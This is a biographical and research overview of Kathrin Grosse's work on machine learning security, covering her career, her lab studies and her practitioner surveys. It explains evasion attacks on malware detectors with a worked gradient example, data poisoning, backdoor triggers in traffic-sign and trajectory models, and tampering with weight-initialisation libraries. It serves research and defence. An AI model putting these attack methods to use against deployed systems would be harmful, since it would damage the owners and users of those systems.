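# Kathrin Grosse: career and research in machine learning security

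## Career, positions and professional service

Kathrin Grosse is a computer scientist who works on machine learning security, which she also calls "AI security". The field studies deliberate attacks on systems that learn from data, and defences against them. She earned her doctorate in Saarbrücken, held postdoctoral posts in Italy and Switzerland, and then worked as a research scientist at IBM Research in Zurich. By September 2026 she was a key researcher at SBA Research, an information security centre in Vienna, and also an independent researcher, according to the centre's profile of her, *Kathrin Grosse*.

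In her early security papers, she and her co-authors attacked malware detectors and other models in the laboratory and tried out defences. Later she asked practitioners, the people who build, deploy or manage machine learning systems in organisations, what they do and what they worry about. More recently she has collected records of real attacks and worked on rules for reporting them. In her talks she repeatedly complains that researchers tend to attack a single model, while companies run whole pipelines, the chains of steps that lead from raw data to a decision. She also complains that researchers alter inputs in unrealistic ways and start from impractical assumptions. Università della Svizzera italiana's *Machine Learning Security in Practice* (2025), the notice of a seminar she gave in Lugano, summarises these criticisms.

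### What it means to attack a learning system

A machine learning model learns its rules from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. After enough emails that people have sorted into spam and not spam, for instance, it can sort new ones by itself. This makes it open to attacks that don't work on ordinary software, in addition to the usual ones. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper that Grosse led with Anastasia Pustozerova of SBA Research, uses a broad definition of "attack" from an international security standard. It covers any attempt to damage, expose, change, disable or steal something of value, or to access or use it without permission.

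An evasion attack changes the input to an already trained model so that the model gives a wrong output. For example, a spammer might write "fr3e m0ney" to get past a filter. The altered message is called an adversarial example. In images, the change can be too small for a person to notice.

A poisoning attack comes earlier and changes the training data so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. Suppose an email provider retrains its filter every week on the messages that users mark as "not spam". If a spammer opens a few thousand accounts and marks his own advertisements as "not spam", he trains the next version of the filter to let them through.

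A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model, and it appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. One way to plant it is to poison the training data. IBM Research's *The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.3.0*, which announces a software library for testing models, gives the standard example of a model that reads ordinary traffic signs accurately but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow sticky note on it for a speed limit sign. The owner is unlikely to notice the backdoor through ordinary testing, because the test images do not have sticky notes on them.

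Model stealing means copying a model without the owner's consent. For example, if a property website estimates the price of any house, a rival could submit thousands of invented houses, record the estimates and train a substitute on them, without ever seeing the original model or the sales data behind it. Grosse (2020) points out in her doctoral thesis, *Why is Machine Learning Security so hard?*, that this harms the owner's intellectual property.

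How much the owner should worry about this depends on the threat model, a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can access. The rival in the last example wants a copy of the model, knows only what the website's form asks for, and can send queries but cannot look inside the model. An employee who can download the model file requires a different threat model and different defences, because limiting the number of queries would not stop him. Grosse's criticism of much of the published research is largely that its threat models often assume the attacker has too much knowledge or access. She argued this in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, a talk at the Swiss security conference Swiss Cyber Storm.

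### From Twitter to machine learning security

Before moving into security, Grosse published four papers between 2012 and 2015 on argumentation and Twitter or on opinion mining, according to the entry *Kathrin Grosse* on the bibliography site CSAuthors. Argumentation is the branch of artificial intelligence that models claims together with the reasons for and against them, and opinion mining extracts what people think about a subject from large numbers of short texts. One of the four papers applied argumentation to an e-government platform. The last, in the journal *AI Communications*, combined it with sentiment analysis, the automatic sorting of texts into favourable and unfavourable ones.

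The same entry lists a former affiliation with the Institute of Cognitive Science at the University of Osnabrück, without dates. She was probably there around the time of the first of these papers, because she had moved to Saarbrücken by October 2013, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Vote now! PhD student Kathrin Grosse nominated as "AI-Newcomer"* (2019). She took her master's degree at Saarland University, supervised by Jilles Vreeken and Gerhard Weikum. Her thesis was titled "An approach for ontological pattern based summarization", so she was apparently still working on summarizing data rather than on attacking machine learning systems.

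Grosse began her doctorate in April 2016 at Saarland University and the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a national research centre in Saarbrücken, with Michael Backes as her advisor. She changed subjects quickly, and CSAuthors lists a first paper on fooling malware classifiers from the same year. That paper began her experiments with Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel.

Grosse's doctorate can be dated to either 2020 or 2021. The thesis, on why nobody had found a satisfactory defence against the attacks then under study, is dated 2020. Biographies that give 2021 use the year of the oral examination, which Grosse took on 20 May 2021.

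### Two internships and a patent

During her doctorate, Grosse interned at IBM in Yorktown, New York, in 2019 and at Disney Research in Zurich in 2020/21, according to *Kathrin Grosse*, her speaker profile for Swiss Cyber Storm's 2024 conference. The IBM internship led to a US patent. The profile doesn't include the subject of the Disney internship.

Grosse is the first of four inventors on the patent *Measuring Overfitting of Machine Learning Computer Model and Susceptibility to Security Threats* (US 11,494,496 B2), followed by Taesung Lee, Youngja Park and Ian Molloy. IBM owns the patent. It filed the application on 30 March 2020, and the patent office granted it on 8 November 2022.

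A model overfits when it fits the particular data it was trained on but misses the general pattern behind them. The inventors' method measures this by sampling noisy points around an input and checking how stable the trained model's decision is across them. They call the result "wobbliness". Statistical tests then use these measurements to estimate how far the model has overfitted to a specific part of the data, and from this the system computes the probability that the model is open to attack. If the probability is high, the system sends a notification or takes a corrective step.

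Backdoors show the link to security most clearly. A model with a backdoor has learned one small pattern, the trigger, very firmly, so its decisions around inputs with the trigger may be steady in a way that reveals the backdoor. One comparison in the patent is between the wobbliness of a model with a backdoor and that of another model, once with the working trigger and once with a random pattern that nobody had trained into it. Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) followed with a research paper on the same subject, *A new measure for overfitting and its implications for backdooring*, about ten weeks after the filing, with Backes as an additional author. They begin by objecting that existing ways of measuring overfitting need a lot of computation and labelled data.

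Grosse has one confirmed patent, from 2022, and some biographies credit her with a second that is unconfirmed. The Lugano notice of June 2025 lists two, as does NOVA LINCS's *From Practical Machine Learning Security to Incident Reporting* (2025), the announcement of a seminar at a Portuguese research centre that November. *Kathrin Grosse*, a contributor profile at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists one, and SBA Research credits her with "a patent". None of the biographies that count two gives a title or number for the second. It may be a double count, since the invention has one number for the published application, US 2021/0303695 A1, and another for the later grant, or it may be a further application from her time at IBM in Zurich.

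### Cagliari, Lausanne, Zurich, Vienna

After her doctorate, Grosse joined Battista Biggio's laboratory at the University of Cagliari. Biggio is a pioneer of research on evasion and poisoning, and Grosse later co-wrote a large survey of poisoning with him, Fabio Roli and others. She moved from Cagliari to EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, to work with Alexandre Alahi on the security of autonomous vehicles.

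The order of these two posts is known, but their dates are uncertain. Biographies place both after the doctorate, which suggests 2021 at the earliest for Cagliari. Her publication list gives a hint about the EPFL date. It includes a 2023 paper on planting backdoors in trajectory prediction, the part of a self-driving system that estimates where other road users will go next, so she had probably taken up the vehicle work by then.

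Grosse most likely moved to IBM Research in Zurich in 2024. Underline's *Kathrin Grosse*, a profile on a site that hosts conference recordings, lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL beside her talk for AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference held in February 2024. The Swiss Cyber Storm profile for the same year lists her at IBM. She kept working with Alahi after the move. *Position: Mind the Gap* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024), a paper on disclosing weaknesses in AI systems, lists Grosse under IBM and Alahi under EPFL.

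Grosse left IBM between late January and September 2026. On 27 January she gave an invited talk in Basel as a research scientist at IBM, according to University of Basel's *The Practice-Research Gap in AI Threat Modeling* (2026). In September her affiliation in the paper by Pustozerova and colleagues was "Independent, Germany", and by that month SBA Research was describing her IBM post in the past tense. *Kathrin Grosse*, her member page at the European research network ELLIS, still listed her at IBM in late September, and CSAuthors still lists EPFL as her current employer, but both profiles are out of date.

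When Grosse's SBA role began is less clear. The September paper lists only Pustozerova, not Grosse, under SBA Research. Perhaps Grosse was appointed after the two had settled the list of authors, or perhaps she did the work independently of SBA. The 25 authors also include Biggio, from Cagliari, and Andreas Wespi, from IBM Research in Zurich, both places where Grosse worked earlier.

### Service, nominations and memberships

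According to the Underline profile from her EPFL years, Grosse has reviewed papers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy and USENIX Security, two leading computer security conferences, and for ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The profile also lists workshops she organised at ICML.

SBA Research also says that she organises SaTML, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning, but does not specify her role. She has sat on its programme committee, which reviews submissions. She is also helping to develop a standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, and has appeared on the OECD's blog. Both relate to the reporting of AI security incidents, which are attacks on AI systems that cause harm.

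Most of her biographies mention that she was an "AI Newcomer" nominee in 2019. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, the German computer science society, ran the contest as part of a year of science events under the federal research ministry. More than 100 young researchers applied, and 30 were shortlisted. The public cast over 11,000 votes online, and on 29 November 2019 Gesellschaft für Informatik (2019) announced ten winners, two in each of five fields. The computer science winners were Niki Kilbertus and Gunay Kazimzade. Grosse was shortlisted but did not win, and none of her biographies claims that she did.

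In 2024 she was an invited member of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The OECD profile and both 2025 seminar notices use this term without explaining what the invitation involved. Invited member is not one of the grades the ACM awards for achievement, such as Distinguished Member or Fellow.

Since September 2025, Grosse has been a member of the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of machine learning researchers across Europe. ELLIS describes its members as leading scientists in the field.

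## Laboratory experiments on attacks and defences

### Hiding malware from a detector

Grosse began her security research by trying to get malicious Android apps past a neural network. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero if it is not. Training adjusts the weights until the final output is usually right. By 2016 researchers had fooled many such networks with evasion attacks, but mostly networks that classify images. In *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (2016), Grosse, Papernot and colleagues applied the method to malware. According to Grosse's thesis, Papernot programmed the attack and the training, Praveen Manoharan programmed one of the defences, and she ran the experiments on reducing the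 number of features.

Malware is harder to alter than an image. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but an app either requests camera access or doesn't. Altered malware also has to keep working, whereas an altered image only has to look the same to a person. An attacker who deletes the code that steals passwords may well get the app past the detector, but the app will then be harmless.

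The researchers therefore let the attack add features but never remove them. It could only add features from the manifest, the file in which an Android app lists its components and the permissions it requests, because an extra line there should not interfere with the code. They also capped the additions at 20 per app. The malicious apps in their data had 62 features on average.

To choose what to add, the attack uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's output would change if a given input went up slightly. Here is a made-up app with six possible features:

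| Feature | In the app? | May the attack add it? | Gradient towards "harmless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that sends text messages | 1 | already there | – |
| Code that reads the contact list | 1 | already there | – |
| Permission to change audio settings | 0 | yes | +0.25 |
| Splash screen | 0 | yes | +0.15 |
| Code that draws 3D graphics | 0 | no, not in the manifest | +0.40 |
| Permission to install other apps | 0 | yes | −0.10 |

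The app starts as the vector (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), and the network gives it a 20% probability of being harmless. The graphics code has the largest gradient but is off limits, so the attack adds the audio permission. The vector becomes (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) and the probability rises to, say, 41%. The attack then recalculates the gradients, because going from 0 to 1 is a big step and the old values may no longer hold. The splash screen now has the largest gradient of the permitted features. Adding it lifts the probability to 56%, so the network labels the app harmless and the attack stops. The attack fails if it reaches the cap before the label changes, or if no permitted feature has a positive gradient.

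The real data came from DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, with 545,333 possible features. The researchers found no public malware detector of this kind, so they trained their own networks. The attack disguised between 35% and 84% of the malware that each network had previously caught. In *Adversarial examples for malware detection*, the version presented at the European security conference ESORICS, Grosse, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported 63% for their main detector. Related networks, trained with a larger share of malware, resisted the attack no better (64% and 69%). A successful disguise took about 14 added features on average.

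The main detector was 98.35% accurate, but a program that called every app harmless would have scored almost 96% on the same data. The detector missed nearly 10% of the malware before anyone attacked it, which was roughly in line with other published detectors at the time.

On each network, the attack used fewer than 100 different features out of more than 230,000 in the manifest. On one network, it gave 87% of the malware the permission to change audio settings.

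These success rates call for caution because the attacker had full access to the network, and because the claim that the altered apps would still work was based on the kind of line the attack added. Grosse notes in her thesis that later researchers went further and transformed the code of actual malware.

The team also tried to defend the detector by reducing the number of features the network used, but this generally made it more vulnerable because each remaining feature then had more influence. When a network used only manifest features, the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%.

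Distillation helped more. In this method, a second network learns from the first one's probabilities (for example, 90% malicious and 10% harmless) instead of plain labels, which makes it less sensitive to small changes. Distillation cut the attack's success rate to 38.5% in the best case, but the second network also missed more ordinary malware. Papernot had earlier used the method on images and cut the rate to about 5%.

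The last defence was to continue training on disguised malware with the correct label. On one network, 100 such examples reduced the attack's success from 73% to 67%, but with 250 it rose again, to as much as 79%.

### Testing for adversarial examples

By the following year, the same five researchers were arguing that distillation and training on adversarial examples both fail once attackers change their method. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tried to detect altered inputs instead. They reasoned that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, since otherwise the model would classify them correctly. This is a weak proof, because models also misclassify ordinary inputs. It also doesn't establish how many examples a defender needs to detect the difference, which the experiments measured.

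A two-sample test checks whether two groups of data could have come from the same source. The researchers measured the distance between the groups with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big( \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A} f(a) \; - \; \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B} f(b) \Big)$$

Here $A$ is the first group of inputs and $B$ the second. Each function $f$ gives every input a score, and the bracket is the average score of the first group minus that of the second. "Sup" means the largest difference that any function in the family $\mathcal{F}$ can produce. Suppose one of the functions scores how grainy an image is, and suspicious images average 0.8 while ordinary ones average 0.2. Then the MMD is at least 0.6. If both groups come from the same source, the MMD is small.

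Even samples from the same source differ somewhat by chance. The researchers therefore resampled the data 10,000 times to estimate how large the MMD gets by chance alone, and concluded that the sources differed if a value at least as large as the observed one would occur less than 5% of the time.

They tried this on handwritten digits, the DREBIN apps and breast cancer data. For most attacks, 50 adversarial examples were enough for detection in all 200 trials. Detecting one attack on the digits took 100. Another, against a decision tree (a model that classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions), went undetected even with 500 examples. It changed only one pixel on average, and its MMD was 0.10, compared with 0.105 for unaltered digits.

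This kind of test shows that a batch contains attacks but not which inputs are adversarial. So the researchers also retrained a digit classifier, which normally has ten outputs, one per digit, with an eleventh output for adversarial examples. The retrained model detected over 99% of the examples from a fast attack that changes the whole image, and about 84% from a slower one that changes few pixels. Its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%.

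On malware, the extra output rarely detected the altered apps, although the attacker had to change 5.8 features on average instead of 2.3. The defence also depended on which attack the model had seen in training. A digit classifier trained only on the fast attack still misclassified 90% of the examples from the slower one. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) described this dependence on known attacks as a weakness and noted that the experiments had used only small models with few classes.

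A more serious criticism had already appeared within months. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) re-examined ten detectors, including the statistical test and the extra output, and evaded all of them. An attacker who knows about a detector can search for an input that fools both it and the classifier, so success against existing attacks is weak evidence that a detector is secure. Carlini and Wagner also concluded that the properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not intrinsic. In a footnote to their paper, Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that their approach was vulnerable to these stronger attacks, but noted that the attacks take more computation.

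Researchers have continued to work on the statistical test. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) attributed its failures to how earlier researchers had used it. They argued that the Gaussian kernel, the standard way of comparing inputs, was too limited. They also argued that earlier researchers had not tuned the test to pick up differences, and had treated adversarial examples as independent of one another when they may not be. After these problems were corrected, the test distinguished adversarial data from natural data. *USAD*, a June 2026 paper on statistical detection, cites both the 2017 test and Carlini and Wagner's critique.

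### Why is machine learning security so hard?

Grosse's doctoral thesis takes this question as its title. She answers that "understanding precedes defenses and attacks", meaning that people have to know how a model works before they can reliably break or protect it. Her first evidence comes from the malware experiments. The calculation an attacker uses to choose which feature to add is almost the same as the one used to train the network, except that training changes the weights and the attack changes the input. Grosse concludes that evasion exploits an inherent property of these models, not a bug that a programmer could fix.

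Her work with Michael Smith and Backes on Gaussian processes extends this to another kind of model. A Gaussian process classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples. A setting called the lengthscale determines how far each example's influence reaches, and a longer lengthscale makes the boundary between the classes smoother.

The three began by showing mathematically that immunity to evasion conflicts with learning. A model can be immune if it labels only inputs so close to a training example that they must belong to the same class, and rejects everything else. But then no example can affect how the model labels inputs near another, and the model learns nothing beyond the examples. A model that generalises may also label inputs outside these safe zones, so its immunity is no longer guaranteed, although an attacker won't necessarily find a mistake there.

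The researchers then ran experiments to look for a lengthscale that was safe against all the attacks, and did not find one. A short lengthscale held up better against crude evasion attacks that made large changes, but usually made it easier to work out which examples were in the training data. A long one usually hid the training data better but revealed the lengthscale itself, which is part of the owner's design. The researchers trained their own models, compared the outputs, and estimated one lengthscale at 17.28 when the true value was 16.0.

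A software library normally supplies the random weights with which a neural network starts training. In the study of initial weights, Grosse and three co-authors considered an attacker who tampers with this library so that it supplies the usual numbers in a harmful order. The altered library groups the small and negative weights so that many units in one layer almost always output zero. It then arranges the next layer's weights so that the outputs of the units that still work are multiplied by negative weights, and very little signal passes through. Since only the order of the numbers changes, their statistics look normal.

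An attacker can leave a few units working to avoid a suspicious total failure. In one experiment, networks that sort pictures of clothing into ten categories reached at most about 50% accuracy with eight working units, while 12 were enough for normal accuracy.

A user who knows about this attack can easily defeat it. To find out whether users would think of it, Grosse searched two question-and-answer sites used by programmers for complaints about badly performing networks and went through 332 posts. Only four posts and two comments contained advice that might have led a victim to the cause, and most of these dealt with somewhat different problems. People more often suggested checking the data, changing the model or looking for bugs. This is decent evidence that few people had the starting weights in mind, but weaker evidence about what an engineer would do after a few weeks of failed training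 runs.

Grosse's thesis also tests a way to detect backdoors, using the measure behind her IBM patent, which checks how steady a model's decisions are around an input. The measure was good at telling planted triggers from random patterns. She then used another group's method to generate possible triggers, including for networks that nobody had tampered with, and her test flagged all of them as backdoors. Ordinary training apparently produces patterns that work much like a backdoor, so a defender who finds one cannot tell whether somebody planted it.

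Grosse argues that even a failed attack can be informative. Other researchers had proposed that a large network contains a small "winning ticket", a subnetwork that performs nearly as well alone. She wondered whether an attacker could sabotage it. But when she trained networks repeatedly from the same initial weights, a different subnetwork emerged each time, and any two overlapped about as much as expected by chance, so an attacker had no fixed target.

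These studies support a weaker claim than the thesis's slogan. Knowing about the attack was enough to defend the initial weights, but not to defend against evasion or backdoors. In the malware work, the order was partly reversed, because the attack came first and revealed which features the network relied on. Grosse acknowledges this when she writes that attacks yield new knowledge about the algorithm.

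### Poisoned data and backdoors in driving

In Cagliari, Grosse turned further towards attacks on training data, known as poisoning. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey by Cinà, Grosse, Biggio, Fabio Roli and others, reviews more than 100 papers from 15 years of research on these attacks. It groups them by whether they aim to make the model worse in general, cause errors on particular inputs, or plant a backdoor. It groups defences by the attacks they are meant to stop. Some defences clean the data before training, while others change the training procedure or inspect the finished model. Most of the examples come from computer vision, but Cinà and colleagues argue that the same scheme also covers other kinds of data.

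*Backdoor Learning Curves*, a 2021 preprint that appeared in its final form in 2025, examines how a model learns a backdoor. It adapts the learning curve, which plots a person's skill against hours of practice. For the stop sign with a sticky note, the researchers would let the model learn from the doctored pictures gradually and record how fast its error on them falls. A steep curve means the model learns the backdoor quickly and is therefore more vulnerable. They also measured how far the model's weights move from their earlier values as it learns the backdoor. The curve works whether an attacker poisons the original training data or tampers with later fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so researchers can compare models without assuming one threat model.

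At EPFL, Grosse studied backdoors in models that predict the paths of other road users. In *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023) tested four triggers, one of which was a braking vehicle. If braking vehicles regularly appear together with a curve in the poisoned training data, the model learns to predict a curve whenever a vehicle brakes, but it still performs well on normal traffic. Another driver can produce this trigger by braking, without a sticker or access to the victim's car, though the attacker must first have got the poisoned examples into the training data.

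One defence, checking whether a predicted path leaves the road, is simple but did not reveal all the triggers. Another, grouping similar cases in the data, looked more promising as an aid for a person searching for backdoors by hand.

Another group had posted a study of this threat, *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (2023), about six months before Messaoud and colleagues wrote that the field had overlooked it. The study describes triggers that a computer search generates and then disguises as realistic driving. Existing defences did little against them, which seems to weaken the case for clustering.

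### From the laboratory to real attacks

All these experiments assume an attacker who has already decided what to do. In the malware study, 63% of previously detected apps evaded the detector after an attacker with a complete copy of it had altered them. This result is not evidence of how often such attacks happen on real phones, how many malware authors could obtain a copy of the detector, or whether they would bother if repackaging the app in some ordinary way worked just as well.

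Assuming a strong attacker makes sense when testing a defence, because a defence that survives one should also survive a weaker attacker. Grosse and colleagues said in the detection paper that they ignored whether altered programs still worked, in order to study the worst case. Such results are misleading when people read them as forecasts. Grosse later found in her surveys that researchers often assume attackers have more access than they would in practice.

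Laboratory experiments cannot show how common attacks are, because the researchers carry out the attacks themselves. Grosse and her co-authors wrote in 2023 that little was known about real-world attacks on machine learning systems, despite the large amount of academic work. They had asked 139 people who worked with such systems in industry about attacks.

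## Interviews and surveys of practitioners

Before that survey, Grosse helped to interview 15 practitioners about their own machine learning systems. In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) used the interviews to study how people who build such systems picture an attack on them. "Adversarial machine learning" is another name for machine learning security. Lukas Bieringer worked at the German company QuantPi. He and Grosse wrote the paper with Backes, Biggio and Katharina Krombholz of CISPA, and they presented it in 2022 at SOUPS, a conference on usable privacy and security.

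A mental model is a person's lasting inner picture of how something works, and it can guide what the person does even when it is wrong. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it to 30 degrees to warm a cold room faster. Similarly, an engineer who pictures every attack as a break-in may protect the passwords but forget the public query form.

### Fifteen interviews with drawings

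The researchers asked each participant to describe one project, draw its pipeline on a digital whiteboard, and mark where somebody might attack it. After that, they described some attacks from the research literature and asked how these would apply to the project. The order mattered because a participant who had just heard about poisoning would probably have drawn it. Five of the 15 participants did not mention attacks on machine learning until the interviewers brought them up.

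Two researchers then labelled the transcripts and drawings independently. Their agreement was 0.71 for the transcripts and 0.85 for the drawings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper dates the interviews to 2019 but says that they moved online because of COVID-19, so they probably took place in 2020.

Model stealing is the clearest example of how participants confused attacks on a model with ordinary security breaches. A thief can copy the model file from a badly protected server, but a rival can also copy the model using only queries, as in the example with the invented houses. Encryption and passwords help protect the file but don't stop the rival, who uses the service much as a customer would.

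One participant, who worked on computer vision, did not want to put models on Android phones because somebody might steal them, and also pointed out that somebody could send in 100,000 images and build a model from the results. Others worried about theft without saying how it would happen. The researchers' label "code breach" occurred six times together with "model stealing" and once without it.

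Participants made similar mistakes about other attacks. One participant, thinking about evasion, wondered whether the attacker would know which keys the company used, which is a question about access control. Another took a "backdoor" to be a malicious Python module. The researchers were partly to blame for this, since their questionnaire used a word with an older meaning in ordinary security. The confusion had limits. Eleven participants mentioned data breaches and three mentioned membership inference (working out from a model's answers whether a record was in its training data), but these two labels occurred together only twice.

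Thirteen participants mentioned defences, and all of them named ordinary ones such as encryption. Eight also mentioned measures that would hinder an attack on the model, such as having a person check the data, but they often used these to improve quality rather than to stop attackers. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or the ability. However, one participant from a cybersecurity company had seen criminals exploit gaps in AI systems to commit semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that the research field existed.

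The interviews also support Grosse's complaint that researchers attack single models. Eleven participants presented their project as a sequence of steps, and six described several uses of machine learning or several pipelines.

A sample of fifteen people is enough to show that the confusion exists, but too small to show how common it is. All fifteen worked at European organisations with fewer than 200 employees. Two multinational companies refused to take part after internal risk assessments.

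### Attacks that practitioners reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 people for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) to collect quantitative data. They recruited through their own contacts and online communities, and did not pay participants. The participants' organisations were in at least 26 countries, though 69% were in the United States and Europe. Most participants (82%) said they knew about machine learning, but only 29% knew about its security.

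Twenty-four participants, or 17.3%, said that somebody had circumvented their AI systems. Their descriptions make this figure look much less alarming:

| What the participant described | Participants |
|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning | 2 |
| Data breach, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Another ordinary attack, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Nothing, or too little to tell | 9 |

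Only five people (3.6% of the sample) clearly described something like an attack on machine learning. Two of the evasion reports concerned self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused this deliberately. Without these two, the figure is about 2%. If all five reports and the nine unclear answers are counted as attacks on models, it is about 10%.

In the most detailed poisoning case, workers labelling training data felt threatened by automation, so they stalled or sabotaged the work.

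Before naming any attack, the researchers asked participants about their most pressing security challenge. Ordinary security came up 35 times and attacks on machine learning 21 times. Participants then read short descriptions of individual attacks, rated their relevance and gave reasons. The commonest reasons, with the number of times each came up, were:

| Attack | Why it is relevant | Why it is not |
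|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | It matters in our application (10) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (14) |
| Evasion | The model would perform worse (11) | Outsiders cannot reach the data (11) |
| Membership inference | It would be a data breach (21) | It does not matter in our application (10) |
| Model stealing | We would lose intellectual property (8) | It does not matter in our application (13) |

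The researchers also included an invented attack among the real ones, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Some participants worried about it, but as a group they rated it significantly lower than the real attacks, so they were not just marking everything as dangerous.

Poisoning was the most feared attack, as it had been in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020). For that paper, Microsoft researchers interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations and asked which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, six chose model stealing, and only two chose adversarial examples, which had been the main focus of academic research.

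Kumar and colleagues suspected that poisoning's rank was partly due to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users to post offensive messages. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Grosse and her co-authors chose their attacks from the earlier ranking.

Of the 25 organisations that gave Kumar and colleagues a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. One security analyst in that study called attacks on these systems "futuristic". Two or three years later, Grosse and colleagues could not confirm that this view was generally held, but their participants were also still very concerned about traditional security.

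### Who worries, and who gets attacked

As Grosse and her co-authors expected, respondents who knew about machine learning security worried more about every real attack in the survey. These respondents also reported more countermeasures, such as documentation and incident response plans. General knowledge of machine learning was associated with more concern only about evasion and membership inference. The survey does not show whether knowledge causes worry or worry leads people to read about the subject.

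Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, found a similar pattern among 12 professionals. Concern about attacks was associated with a background in security but not with one in machine learning. The evidence is weak because, in a group of 12, a single different answer could move a result across the usual cut-off of p = 0.05, where p is the probability of seeing a link at least this strong by chance. One measure of security background gave p = 0.035, and one measure of machine learning background gave p = 0.056.

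The same researchers had 15 students try two hacking challenges, one of which was to poison a shop's chatbot so that it would misclassify a cookie. Afterwards, more of them rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated. The volunteers were security or hacking-game enthusiasts, so they were probably easy to persuade.

Other hypotheses in the survey of 139 practitioners had weaker support. Healthcare workers, who handle sensitive records, were no more worried than others about membership inference. Employees of IT security companies rated backdoors (p = 0.002), evasion (p = 0.02) and membership inference (p = 0.026) as more relevant than other participants did. Only the backdoor result would remain significant after a standard correction for testing five attacks, which lowers the cut-off to 0.01.

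Practitioners tended to have more countermeasures if they had experienced a circumvention, expected an attack, or had had models in production for longer. Having experienced a circumvention did not predict concern about any particular attack.

None of the factors the researchers tested predicted who had experienced a circumvention. These were industry, company size, how long the organisation had used machine learning, and the participant's role and knowledge. There were only 24 positive answers, and they combined cryptocurrency mining with sabotaged training data, so the test could easily have missed a real pattern, such as more data poisoning at large companies.

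### Matching published attacks to real systems

Grosse's next survey focused on access to models, because practitioners usually know whether outsiders can query their model, even though they may not know whether anyone has attacked it. She wrote the paper with Bieringer, Alahi and Tarek Besold of TU Eindhoven for USENIX Security 2024, and it has the same title as her Swiss Cyber Storm talk.

Between April and July 2023, Grosse and her colleagues recruited 271 practitioners through social media, personal contacts and online communities. Each practitioner chose one project and reported whether third parties could access its training data, model, inputs and outputs. The most common arrangement, in 32.8% of cases, let outsiders send queries and see the answers. Another 25.1% allowed no access.

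The researchers then compared these answers with what an attacker needs in the published threat models:

| Attack | What the outsider must reach | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Training data and inputs | 4.7% |
| Evasion with full knowledge of the model | The model and inputs | 4.1% |
| Evasion without access to the model | Inputs | 34.6% |
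| Model stealing | Inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference (deducing properties of the training data) | The model | 4.8% |

For each of the six kinds of attack, an attacker could therefore get the necessary access somewhere in practice, though this does not show that anyone has used it. According to the table, only 4.1% of participants gave outsiders the full access to the network that Grosse's early malware experiments assumed.

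The other half of the result is that researchers often give the attacker too much. For model stealing, the survey compared the number of queries that 40 published papers needed with the number that participants allowed:

| Queries | Papers that need this many | Participants who allow this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 36.5% |
| Fewer than 100 | 5 | 15.6% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 9 | 4.8% |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 16 | 7.4% |
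| More than 100,000 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Unlimited | – | 15.5% |

The remaining 19.1% did not answer. Twenty-five of the 40 papers fall between 100 and 100,000 queries, but only 12.2% of participants set their limit in that range. Most participants allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

Those 25 attacks could work on more than 12.2% of the systems, because systems with no limit are open to them too. An attack that needs 1,000 queries fits the 7.4%, the 1.1% and the 15.5%, or 24% in total. One that needs 100,000 fits 16.6%, so cutting the number of queries a hundredfold adds only 7.4 percentage points. Getting below 100 matters more, because an attack that needs exactly 100 queries fits 28.8% of the systems, while one that needs only a handful could fit up to 44.4%.

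Even these numbers are imprecise. The lowest answer in the published questionnaire is "fewer than 10", with no separate option for "none", so some of the 36.5% may allow a few queries. The number of unlimited systems could also fall quickly, since their owners only have to set a limit. Grosse, Bieringer, Besold and Alahi advise other researchers not to rely on a setting that is so easy to change.

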